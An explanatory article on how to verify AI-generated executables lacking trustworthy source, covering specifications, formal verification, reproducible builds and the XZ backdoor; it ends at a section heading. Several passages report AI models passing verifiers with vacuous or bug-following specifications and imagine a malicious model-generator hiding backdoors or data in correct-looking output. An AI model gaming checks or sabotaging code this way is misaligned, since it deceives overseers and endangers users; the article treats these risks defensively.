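# Verifying machine-generated executables without trustworthy source code

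## What source code does for trust, and what is lost without it

People normally write a program as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust, with names and comments that other people can read. A compiler translates this text into an executable (or binary), a file of machine instructions that a processor runs directly. Some compilers instead produce bytecode, which contains instructions for a virtual machine, such as the one that runs contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Most checks that organisations use to decide whether software is safe to run start from the source. Reviewers read it, version-control tools record each change to it, and anyone who doubts a published executable can try to recompile the source and compare the two files.

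AI models can now produce an executable without source code, or with so much source code that nobody reads all of it. Whoever must decide whether such a program may run has the bytes, the producer's statements about them, and whatever tools can extract from them. Verifying the program means establishing, on better evidence than the producer's word, what it will and will not do.

### From source to machine code

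Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) likens a compiler to a conveyor belt. The compiler splits the source into tokens, parses the tokens into a tree and a table of symbols, and rewrites the tree in a lower-level form, called the intermediate representation, on which standard optimisations work. It then maps that form to machine instructions and writes them to a file.

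Here is a small C function that a cash machine might use:

```c
#define DAILY_LIMIT 500

/* Limit set by the fraud team. Ask them before raising it. */
int may_withdraw(int amount) {
    return amount <= DAILY_LIMIT;
}
```

The comment and the name `DAILY_LIMIT` disappear before the compiler even builds its tree. After the widely used compiler Clang has optimised the function, the intermediate representation looks like this, lightly trimmed:

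```llvm
define i32 @may_withdraw(i32 %0) {
  %2 = icmp slt i32 %0, 501
  %3 = zext i1 %2 to i32
  ret i32 %3
}
```

The parameter `amount` is now `%0`, a 32-bit number with no hint that it stands for money. The test has changed too. "At most 500" has become "less than 501", which means the same for whole numbers, but an auditor who searches for the fraud team's limit will no longer find it. The last step gives machine code for an ordinary PC processor:

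```
31 c0                xor  eax, eax    ; set the result to 0
81 ff f5 01 00 00    cmp  edi, 501    ; compare the amount with 501
0f 9c c0             setl al          ; if it is smaller, make the result 1
c3                   ret              ; go back to the caller
```

Only the twelve bytes on the left are in the executable. A disassembler can work out the middle column from them, and the notes on the right were added for the reader. The type `int` survives only in the choice of one instruction. If the byte `9c` were changed to `92`, the processor would treat the amount as a number that cannot be negative. The function's name may survive in a table at the end of the file, unless the producer strips it out. In Ethereum bytecode the same comparison can take as few as five bytes, `61 01 f4 12 15`, which push 500 onto a stack, test whether 500 is less than the amount beneath it, and reverse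 the answer.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* that some loss of information is inevitable, even in compilers with several levels of intermediate representation. Many different source texts also compile to the same bytes, so a tool working backwards from the bytes can recover one possible source but can't tell which one the programmer wrote. Some details of the source do survive compilation. In July 2026, Willison searched the executable of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for readable text and found the names of 563 source files. Such details are useful leads but weak evidence, because a producer can put any file name into an executable.

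engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) lists what developers give up when they give up source: comparing versions, reviewing changes, tracing a crash to a line, moving the program to another kind of processor. The essay also concludes that nobody can audit what they cannot read. That goes too far, because analysts do read machine code, and the twelve bytes above are not hard. The real difficulties are that an executable may hold tens of megabytes of them, and that the bytes show what the processor will do without showing why. Nothing in them records that the fraud team chose the limit.

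### Four ways to lack trustworthy source

Source code helps an evaluator judge a program only to the extent that the source corresponds to the executable. Trustworthy source here means readable source that someone has shown to correspond to the executable. An evaluator can lack it in four ways.

Sometimes a model emits machine instructions directly, so no source code exists and the nearest thing to it is the user's request. An evaluator can then compare the bytes only with a statement of what the program should do, if anyone has written one.

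More often, source exists but may not match the executable. A vendor supplies a repository and an installer, with only its own assurance that the installer was built from that repository. Even an honest vendor can be wrong if a compromised compiler added something during compilation. A model that does a compiler's job creates the same uncertainty, because it generates its output anew each time and the source does not determine the result.

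Source code can match the executable and still be too large or too strange for people to read. In that case, nobody knows what the program contains, even though nothing is hidden.

Finally, somebody may have written the source afterwards to explain the executable. In *Turbo Pascal 3.02A, deconstructed*, Willison (2026) had Claude decompile and annotate a 39,731-byte program from 1985, and judged that it had done a great job. Such source is a hypothesis about the executable and can be wrong even when it reads well. This is why the benchmarks that *SoK* (2026) reviews measure whether recovered code recompiles and how it behaves when it runs, as well as how good it looks. An evaluator who believes that such source came before the executable may trust it far too much.

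### How far practice has gone

On 11 February 2026, Babu and Hu reported for Reuters that Elon Musk had told a staff meeting at xAI, his AI company, that people would stop bothering with coding, "maybe even by the end of this year": "The AI just creates the binary directly." Retellings soon dropped the "maybe", including engrlog's, which also quotes Musk as saying that AI can make a much more efficient binary than any compiler.

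As of early December 2026, the forecast does not describe how people make software. The big AI-written programs that developers have described in public this year are source code, which ordinary compilers translate. Musk has since made a broader prediction of superhuman AI at anything digital by the end of 2027, which Marcus (2026) quotes with open disbelief in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Cost probably explains part of the delay. Glauber Costa, the founder of Turso and a longtime Linux contributor, made this point in a remark that engrlog quotes. Compiling takes a little processor time, while a model uses tokens, and an AI that became better at the job than today's compilers would do best to write a new compiler and use that.

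The narrower claim about efficiency has held up better. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 159 studies of language models in compilation partly by how much the model may write. A model that only picks among a compiler's existing options is fairly safe because every option is valid, but one that translates the program itself can break it, so its output needs a separate check. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) calls it "neural compilation" when a model turns source or intermediate representation into assembly, the written form of machine instructions.

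In an early test, Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave four models twenty short numerical routines in C. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced correct assembly about 28% of the time for PC processors and 35% for the ARM processor in a laptop. For most of the errors, the assembler, which turns written instructions into bytes, rejected the code. But 622 of the errors the team counted were programs that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

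By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could translate programs from Triton, a language for graphics processors (GPUs), straight into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. In *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026), a test system assembled each candidate, ran it on random inputs alongside a reference, timed it and returned the measurements to the model, which planned changes and tried again until its budget ran out. The finished code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of tuned output from the Triton compiler. On a standard matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4's code had reached only 0.73 times the speed of the compiler's code, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match the compiler.

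The faster code was also harder to check. The model used more than 100 PTX instruction variants that never appeared in the Triton compiler's output, and Volta, the leading tool for proving PTX programs equivalent, did not cover the newer GPU features the code relied on. When Costa and colleagues restricted the model to instructions that Volta supported, the speed advantage disappeared. They extended Volta to the newest GPUs but still list obstacles to proving that the checker itself is sound. If this pattern holds elsewhere, existing checkers will be least able to handle the machine-written code that people most want to run.

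These GPU programs are short, and each has a source program to compare it with. *An AI writes the machine code*, a website by llmtobinary, shows a case with no source at all. A model writes bytes for an imaginary processor, and visitors watch them run. The site's makers designed the processor so that AI could program it, so the demonstration provides little evidence about real machines.

In other cases the problem is the volume of code. The best documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, who now works at Anthropic, used a pre-release Claude model to translate 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. The work took eleven days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and added about a million lines. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others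 were shown only the change and told to find fault with it. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies and read "a lot" of the code by hand next to the original. One person could not have read every line, since a million lines in eleven days is about 64 lines a minute, day and night.

The test suite was the main substitute for human review. It makes more than a million checks, and because it was written in a third language, TypeScript, it could be used unchanged on both versions. The new version passed the suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it. It still had 19 known regressions, all since fixed, but it also fixed 128 old bugs.

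One of those regressions appeared only in the executable that users received. The Zig code had placed a necessary action inside an assertion, a check that in Bun's Zig code ran in every build. The matching Rust line looked almost identical, but release builds leave out Rust's `debug_assert!` and anything inside it, including that action. The test versions that developers ran worked properly, and the copies of Claude that reviewed the code had missed the error.

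Bun was also a favourable case because it had an older version to imitate and thousands of test files, while new software often has neither. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 100,000-line compiler that sixteen agents wrote from scratch for about $20,000. It can build Linux, but Shape of Code notes that it misses many semantic errors in the programs it compiles. In *The end of programming*, Dix (2026) expects people to leave most new code unread. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit expects new code to stop looking like human code.

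### Two limits on any checker

No tool can make up for missing source by answering every question about a program from its bytes. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what the program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Printing a certain password on some input is such a property. Containing the byte `c3` is not behavioural, and a simple search can check for it.

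The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program prints the password. For any program P and input x, we could build a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x inside an interpreter that discards P's output, and prints the password if P stops. Q prints the password exactly when P stops on x, so running the detector on Q would reveal whether P stops on x. No algorithm can do that for every P and x, so the detector cannot exist.

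Rice's theorem concerns a single algorithm that must handle all programs, so it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one. `may_withdraw` has four instructions and no loops, and a page of reasoning would show that it returns 1 exactly when the amount is below 501. Practical tools work within the theorem's limits by answering "unknown" for some programs, rejecting some harmless ones, or accepting only a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed bound. A tool can also leave the producer to find a proof and only check the result, which is a mechanical task. Bytecode delivered with proofs is based on this idea. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an evaluator from refusing any program that comes without a proof.

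The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly it does not apply to real computers, which have finite memory. This exception is little help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, more than any machine will ever go through.

Testing runs into a different limit, which is plain arithmetic. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that gives someone access or control when a secret condition holds. Suppose `may_withdraw` had one, and approved a single secret amount far above the limit. The amount is a 32-bit number with about 4.3 billion possible values. At a billion tests a second, a tester gets through all of them in 4.3 seconds and finds it. Now give the function a second input, a 64-bit account number, and let the backdoor approve anything for one secret account. Trying every account number, with just one large amount each, takes

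2<sup>64</sup> ÷ (10<sup>9</sup> per second × 31,557,600 seconds per year) ≈ 585 years.

An hour of testing at that speed has about one chance in five million of hitting the secret value. A million machines in parallel could try every value in about five hours, so a tester who can afford them can find a 64-bit trigger. The attacker can respond by using 128 bits, which adds eight bytes and multiplies the work by 18 billion billion.

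Tests are much better at finding mistakes than at finding sabotage. Costa and colleagues use random inputs that provoke overflow and lost precision, where honest errors in numerical code tend to occur. But a saboteur can choose a trigger value that no such test would reach. Someone reading the code may notice an odd comparison with a constant within minutes, so reading and testing are poor substitutes for each other when looking for sabotage.

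### What an evaluator may want to establish

"Is this program safe?" is too vague a question for any of these methods. An evaluator may want to establish any of four claims, and good evidence for one may not support another at all.

Origin is the claim that these exact bytes came from a stated producer by a stated process. The evaluator can use it to determine whom to hold responsible and whether anyone altered the file on the way, but a malicious program can also have a well-documented origin.

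Absence of hidden behaviour means that the program does nothing beyond its stated job on any input, including inputs nobody would think to try. A clean test run cannot establish this because there are too many cases to test, as the 585-year figure above shows.

Correct function is the claim that a program does what its users need. A program can perform every required task and still copy its users' data to a stranger, unless the requirements forbid that. Somebody also has to decide what "correct" means. For example, `may_withdraw` approves a withdrawal of −100, and a reviewer can't tell from the source or the machine code whether the bank wants that.

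Confinement is the claim that the program cannot reach anything outside set limits, whatever its code does. This claim is attractive when the code is unreadable because the evidence for it comes mostly from the program's surroundings. A sandbox, which is an environment that enforces such limits, could keep `may_withdraw` away from the network and the disk, but a faulty version could still approve a withdrawal of 5,000.

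## Stating what the program must and must not do

Somebody at the bank has to decide whether `may_withdraw` should approve a withdrawal of −100. With source code, the bank could record the decision in a comment or a test beside the function. Without source code, it needs a separate specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do. The specification for this function can be one sentence: "return 1 exactly when the amount is between 1 and 500, and otherwise return 0". A second sentence can record that the fraud team chose the limit.

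For an executable without trustworthy source, the specification may be the only text about the program that a person can read from beginning to end. The other checks also depend on it. A proof can show only that the executable meets the clauses somebody wrote, and a sandbox enforces only the limits somebody chose, so neither can detect a mistake in the specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) advises reviewers to audit the specification instead of every line of generated code. This is sensible only if something else checks the code against the specification.

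### What to write down

A precondition states which inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition states what must be true of the result. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition for every input the precondition allows. On all other inputs, the program may do anything and still pass. If the bank's specification covered only positive amounts, an executable that opened a network connection on receiving −7,201 would satisfy it. The specification should therefore cover bad inputs too, or a trusted component must filter them out first.

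The specification also has to state what must stay unchanged, which specialists call a frame condition. Many source languages enforce part of this automatically, because their rules stop one function from overwriting another's private data. Machine code can write to any memory its process is allowed to modify, so the specification has to list what the program may change and forbid the rest. The same applies to files and network calls. For example, allowing the program only to read the invoices folder and write `report.csv` is safer than listing forbidden acts, because nobody can think of every act to forbid.

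The specification also needs to limit time and memory. In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write a compression program with a proof that its output was correct for every input. The first version crashed within about a tenth of a second on 4 MB of text because it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The specification did not limit stack use, and the proof did not cover it.

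Some properties are too hard to state or prove. The specification should list these omissions so that whoever runs the program knows what still needs a defence. The usual omission is exact timing. A program can give correct answers and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes.

Monperrus advises that a specification should take at most fifteen minutes to read, or about 1,500 words, and should describe what the program does instead of how. Having two engineers, or two independent models, implement it exposes ambiguity wherever their programs behave differently. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specification is clear, since two similar models may fill a gap in the same way.

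### A sorting routine, clause by clause

Suppose the program must sort a list of whole numbers. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order. Here it is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, followed by the clause that people tend to forget:

```dafny
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  // the output is in order
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
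  // the output is a permutation of the input
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

With the first clause alone, a verifier would accept a program that always returns an empty list, because the clause is about pairs of positions and an empty list has none. The second clause rules this program out by requiring each number to occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. For the input [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] satisfies both clauses.

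The two clauses fully specify the output, but they don't cover anything else the program might do. Each row in the table below adds a requirement to the ones above it.

| Requirement added | A program that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list every time |
| The output is as long as the input | Returns the right number of zeros |
| The output is a permutation of the input | Sorts correctly and sends a copy of the list to a stranger |
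| No files, no network, no writes outside the output and the program's own working memory | Sorts correctly, but never finishes on one secret list |
| Finishes within a second on any list of up to a million numbers | Sorts correctly, but takes slightly longer when the first number is odd |

Sorting records instead of numbers opens another gap in the specification. If two invoices have the same date, either may come first, and both results are sorted permutations of the input. With 40 such pairs, a program can hide 40 bits of other data in a correctly sorted list. The specification can prevent this by including a rule for breaking ties.

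### Honest mistakes and malice

How far an evaluator has to go down that table depends on the generator. A generator that only makes unintentional errors may misinterpret a clause or fail to handle the empty list, but it wouldn't deliberately hide data in the order of invoices. Clauses about the output, basic resource limits and tests near the boundaries will catch most of its errors, and it will usually fill a gap in the specification as an ordinary programmer would.

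A verified specification can be useless even without malice. Houdini, an older, non-AI tool, proposes preconditions and postconditions from templates and deletes the ones that a verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found that in 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. Those proofs were sound but guaranteed nothing about the program's behavior on valid inputs. Letting an AI model retry until a verifier accepts its work creates similar pressure toward useless specifications.

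A malicious generator can exploit any gap in the specification, so the evaluator needs a closed list of permitted effects, and clauses that cover every input, not only those a tester would think of. The specification must leave freedom in the output only where the evaluator intends it. The generator must also be unable to alter the specification or swap the program under test. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed a verifier, and in 840 cases the code had changed along with the specification. Most of these changes were probably clumsy attempts to make the proof work, but the verifier had still checked a different program.

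### Two designs that treat code as disposable

In March 2026, Monperrus tested whether a specification alone is enough to generate a working coding agent, a program that takes a task in words and writes or edits code. A language model wrote the specification in 926 words of ordinary English. Claude Code received it with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". The resulting agent then wrote a second working agent from the same specification and instruction. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the thing to keep and improve, since anyone can regenerate the code from it.

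The experiment showed that regeneration works for a small program and a recent model. The evidence that either agent was correct is a manual check against an English description, which can be interpreted in many ways. The experiment also did not test for hidden behaviour. Monperrus points out that a compromised model could affect every generation of the code while the specification stays clean, much as in a trusting-trust attack on a compiler.

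Djinnlang, from September 2026, replaces English with logic. The programmer writes only constraints, and a conventional translator turns them into Dafny statements with empty slots. A coding agent fills the slots with code and proofs, and Dafny's verifier checks them. The language also demands a proof that the specification is unambiguous. Write pre(x) for "x is a permitted input" and q(x, o) for "the constraints allow output o for input x". The agent must prove that

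for all x, o₁, o₂: if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂

for all x: if pre(x), then some o satisfies q(x, o).

The first line means that no input has two acceptable outputs, and the second means that every permitted input has at least one. "The output is in order" fails the first condition because it allows both [1, 2] and the empty list for the input [2, 1]. The invoice specification also fails that condition until someone adds a tie-breaking rule.

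Henniger and colleagues designed the tool to guard against both subversive and careless models. Before each check, it regenerates the statements from the programmer's text and confirms that the agent's file contains them word for word. It also searches for the Dafny keywords that let a proof assume what it should prove.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256 proof obligations for three test programs: a Sudoku solver, a compressor and an interpreter for a small language. GPT-6 Astra also produced the translator from a 4,088-line specification, with 31,823 lines of proof. During drafting, four obligations could not be proved because the specification was wrong, so the method also catches some of the programmer's errors.

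The guarantee covers what a program outputs and, for programs that interact with the outside world, which actions it takes and in what order. It doesn't cover speed. On hard Sudoku puzzles, Fable 5.1's first solver took 0.65 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra's had not finished after fifteen minutes, though both had passed the same proofs. A malicious model could deliberately write a program that slow, on inputs of its choosing. Djinnlang also can't yet express concurrency, or rules such as "no network traffic after the program reads the password". The guarantee holds only if Djinnlang's trusted base, which the guarantee doesn't check, is correct. This base includes the translator, the verifier and the code that connects the program to the outside world. It also includes the compiler that produces the executable, because the proofs are about the Dafny code it compiles.

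### How often AI-written specifications are empty, weak or wrong

Few organisations have staff who write formal specifications, so models will write many of them. Passing a verifier is poor evidence that a model-written specification is good.

Some specifications are empty. Of the verified specifications that Misu and colleagues collected, 22.7% had no postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an earlier system for writing verified programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as its model. On a standard set of small Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The model was following the example in its prompt, which also had no postcondition and put the expected answers in test statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

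Other specifications omit something essential. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The specification requires the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would accept [9]. Of 7,081 accepted results for programs in Rust, only 42.3% passed all the semantic checks. That figure probably overstates the problem for today's models, because the study used older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and many of the failures were only failed attempts to prove that the specification matched a reference. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a failed proof may result from a bad specification, a weak prover or a hard theorem.

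Wrong specifications are a particular danger when a model can see the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement together with C code that contained a bug, without mentioning the bug. Only about a quarter of the 903 buggy programs received a specification that demonstrably matched the requirement. Outright false approvals were much rarer. GPT-5.5 had 33, and in 27 of them the specification had followed the faulty code rather than merely being too weak. An evaluator who asks a model to derive a specification from a recovered executable runs the same risk, and a backdoor may also end up in the specification as a requirement.

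Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* with a system that tests each specification before any code exists. By their assessment, it captured the intended meaning in 97.4% of 188 textbook-sized problems. The benchmark's own reference specifications did worse, with defects in 16 of 189. Results on problems this small are no reason to expect such rates for a payment system.

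### Testing the specification

The easiest test of a specification is whether it excludes anything. A simple search finds missing postconditions, and a verifier can try to prove that the precondition is never true or that the postcondition is always true. This catches only the crudest failures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found 104 such cases among their 7,081.

Testing a specification on examples catches more defects. For each example input with a known answer, Feng and colleagues check that the specification permits the input, accepts the right answer and rejects every other answer they can generate. One draft specified a yes-or-no function with "if the result is yes, the list has the property". For a list with the property, it accepted the right answer, "yes", but also accepted "no", because it didn't restrict when the program could answer "no". Replacing "if" with "exactly when" fixed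 this. The testing took nine minutes to find 13 defects in the published benchmark, but it missed three specifications that were too strict only in cases the examples didn't cover.

Evaluators can also run the specification and the program on the same inputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a tool that stops a C program as soon as it violates its specification, and compared the outcome with the known right answers. If the tool lets a wrong program finish, the specification is too weak or has copied the bug, and if it stops a correct program, the specification is too strict. For an executable, evaluators can check the specification against recorded inputs and outputs, provided they can get the right answers from a source other than the program.

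Mutation testing tests a specification by damaging the program and checking whether the damaged version still satisfies it. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) describe a program that should return the elements common to two lists. After they deleted the lines that add elements to the result, the program always returned an empty list, but Dafny still accepted it. The specification required every returned element to be in both lists, but not every shared element to be returned.

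The same idea works on machine code. Changing `9c` to `92` in `may_withdraw` alters its answers only for negative amounts, so a specification that both versions satisfy does not fully determine the answers for negative amounts. However, many mutations do not change behaviour, and a person has to sort those out. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications. The results also depend on how the mutants are generated. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), about a fifth of the postconditions that looked complete under one method were incomplete under another.

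Independent reviewers find errors that these tools miss, and the tools find errors that reviewers miss. In *AuXSpec* (2026), human review and formal proof together found specification errors in 14 problems of a 300-problem benchmark, but both methods found errors in only three of those problems. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that automated measures caught five faulty specifications that human labellers had missed. Reviewers should work from the original request and form their own view of the requirements before they see the code, since models, at least, are easily swayed by it.

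Only the people who want the program can settle what it should do, and most of them don't read formal logic. *Intent Formalization* describes a tool, TiCoder, that shows users concrete tests to approve or reject and discards the candidates that conflict with their answers. For `may_withdraw`, one such test would have the bank decide whether a withdrawal of −100 should go through.

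## Checking where the executable came from

A specification is useful only if the evaluator checks the same file that will run. The evaluator therefore needs to know who produced that file and from what. If source code exists, the best evidence of the file's origin is that rebuilding it from the source produces the same bytes. It is much harder to reproduce a file that a model generated from a prompt.

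### Repeating a build

Members of Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a version of Linux, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015. The project defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the resulting files bit for bit (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

To identify the exact inputs, the builder first records a hash of the source archive and of every library the build uses. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

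The builder then fixes the build environment, including the exact versions of the compiler and other tools. Debian lists these in a `.buildinfo` file for each package. Nix, a tool for building and installing packages, works from a recipe that names everything the build may use, and runs the build in a sandbox that hides everything else. *Nix* (2026) cites a test on more than seven million packages in which Nix recreated the environment 99.99% of the time.

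Two builds in identical environments can still give different bytes, so the builder has to remove other sources of variation:

- **Timestamps.** If a C program contains `__DATE__`, the compiler replaces it with today's date. Builders set a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed time, and cooperating tools use that time instead of the clock.
- **File order.** Two disks may list the same folder in different orders, and a linker that takes files as they come will then arrange the executable differently. Sorting the list first solves this.
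- **Paths.** Debugging information often includes the folder where the build ran, such as `/home/anna/build`. Everyone can build in a folder with the same name, or tell the compiler to leave the path out.
- **Parallelism.** Jobs that run side by side finish in a different order each time, and some builds copy the machine's number of processor cores into their output.

Some variation is deliberate. In March, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a Rust library that can draw random numbers during compilation, so every build of a program that uses this option differs.

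Finally, several independent parties rebuild the program on their own machines and compare hashes. To insert code unnoticed during the build, an attacker must then compromise all of them. If the hashes differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both files and shows where the files differ.

### How much software passes

Debian's checker rebuilds the packages that Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported that on ordinary PC processors it had reproduced 95.6% of the processor-specific packages in the current release, trixie, and 97.2% in the next one, forky. In a separate stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions, Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages as reproducible and 3.3% as not, and most of the rest failed to build.

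That month Debian also made reproducibility a rule rather than a goal. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, out of the next release. In a follow-up message, Gevers said there would be exceptions. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

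The largest study of the question covers nixpkgs, the package collection built with Nix. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023 and compared the results with the files the project had distributed at the time. Apart from a sharp dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% matched, with a rising trend. The April 2023 snapshot reached just over 90%, a figure *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) still uses.

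The cause of most mismatches is unknown. Malka and colleagues searched the differences automatically and found build dates in 14.8% of the unreproducible packages, environment variables in 2.2%, random build identifiers in 2.2% and details of the builder's operating system in 1.3%. Together these explain only 19.7% of the cases. Most of the rest are probably also harmless, since a single tool can make thousands of packages unreproducible. In June 2020, for example, an update to Python's installer cut the share of reproducible Python packages to 6%, and by April 2023 it was back above 98%. But an evaluator can't tell a harmless mismatch from sabotage without investigating it, and maintainers rarely investigate. Of 100 fixes that the team sampled, 93 did not mention reproducibility, and most were routine updates that happened to remove the problem.

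Results are worse where nobody has insisted on reproducibility. Reproducible Builds' July report (2026) summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Two automated rebuilding systems produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of them. With a tool that ignores differences known to be harmless, the figures rose to 60.2% and 78.9%, counting only rebuilds whose source matched. Using such a tool adds its rules to the trusted base, because a rule that ignores too much could hide a real change.

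Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report covers 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, had once reproduced. Researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those builds came out identical, so about 78% of the versions passed again. Missing dependencies caused most of the build failures. An evaluator who may need to repeat a build in five years should keep copies of everything the build used.

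### What a match proves, and the XZ backdoor

Suppose five independent builders all get the published executable from the published source. Unless they colluded or share a compromised tool, the executable is what their tools make from that source, and nobody altered it during the build or afterwards. Their matching results are not evidence that the inputs to the build are benign. An infected build tool can put the same implant into every rebuild from clean source, as Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*.

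The backdoor in XZ, a compression program found on most Linux systems, shows why it matters which inputs people compare. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that remote logins on some test machines were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The cause was hidden code in XZ's library, liblzma. The login program did not itself use liblzma, but Debian and some other distributions had modified the program so that it loaded the library indirectly. The hidden code took over a function that checks login keys, so whoever held a particular key could run commands on the machine.

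A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years earning the project's trust, and had split the backdoor into two parts. Most of the code was in the project's public git repository, which records its source, hidden in compressed files disguised as test data. The other part was a few altered lines in a build script, `build-to-host.m4`, that triggered the backdoor's installation. Those lines were only in the release tarballs, the source archives that Jia Tan packed, signed and published for distributions to build from. During a build, the script unpacked the hidden code and linked it into the library if the build was for Linux on a PC processor, used the usual GNU tools and was part of making a Debian or RPM package.

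An ordinary reproducibility check would almost certainly have passed, because every builder would have started from the same backdoored tarball and produced the same backdoored library. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, found XZ reproducible in all 17 of the earlier nixpkgs snapshots. Checking the tarball's signature would not have helped either, because the signature was genuine.

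Comparing the tarball with the repository would have turned up the altered script, but among many harmless differences. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, notes that release archives usually contain many generated files and copies of other projects' code that are not in git. The attacker's change added fewer than thirty lines, with plausible comments. Regenerating the tarball from the repository by a published recipe is better, because any remaining difference then needs an explanation. Regenerating XZ's archive with an unmodified copy of `build-to-host.m4` would have exposed the trigger. The database project PostgreSQL already makes its tarballs reproducible, and Debian developers have begun to check other projects' archives with a service called orig-check, which Reproducible Builds (2025) described in December.

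Malka also built XZ once from the tarball and once from the repository, and compared the two libraries. Extra files in the tarball don't matter for this test unless they change the result. For the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical, because the backdoor was triggered only by Debian or RPM package builds, and NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix, makes neither. When Malka set one variable to make the build look like an RPM build, the library from the tarball was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained functions that the other lacked. The comparison works only if the builder reproduces the conditions that trigger the backdoor, and an evaluator usually won't know what they are. The safest choice is to build exactly as the intended users' distribution does.

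Jia Tan could have defeated all these comparisons by committing the trigger to the repository too, but presumably didn't because anyone reading the repository could then have found it. Reproducible builds are valuable mainly because they force an attacker to put the malicious code into the source, where people can read it. They did not help with the fake test files, which were already in the repository. Nobody could read those files by eye, and no test used them in the first backdoored release.

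### Repeating a generation

If a model writes source code and someone keeps it, an evaluator can treat that source as the input and repeat only the compilation. If the model emits machine code directly, the evaluator can instead give the same model the same prompt and check whether it produces the same bytes. Monperrus recommends fixing the model version, running the generation in a controlled environment and logging every step. Repeating the generation exactly requires all of the following.

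| What to record | Why a repetition can fail without it |
|---|---|
| A hash of the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training | The provider may change the model and keep its name |
| The whole prompt, including hidden instructions and attached files | Even an extra space can change the answer |
| Every tool output, in order: files read, web pages, test results, error messages | Each one becomes part of the model's next input |
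| The sampling settings and the seed | The seed determines the "random" choices between likely words |
| The inference software, meaning the programs that run the model, and its settings | Another version may do the same arithmetic in another order |
| The type and number of processors | Software picks different routines for different chips |

Tool outputs are the hardest of these to collect. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and some results, such as timings, change from run to run. The evaluator can replay the recorded outputs instead of running the tools again. This tests whether the model would have written this program after seeing those outputs, but not whether the outputs were real. If many agents work at once, as the 64 copies of Claude did on Bun, the log must also record the order in which each one saw the others' changes.

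A customer of a commercial AI service usually can't record the model's weights, because the provider keeps them secret. Only the provider, or an auditor it gives access to, could then repeat the generation.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

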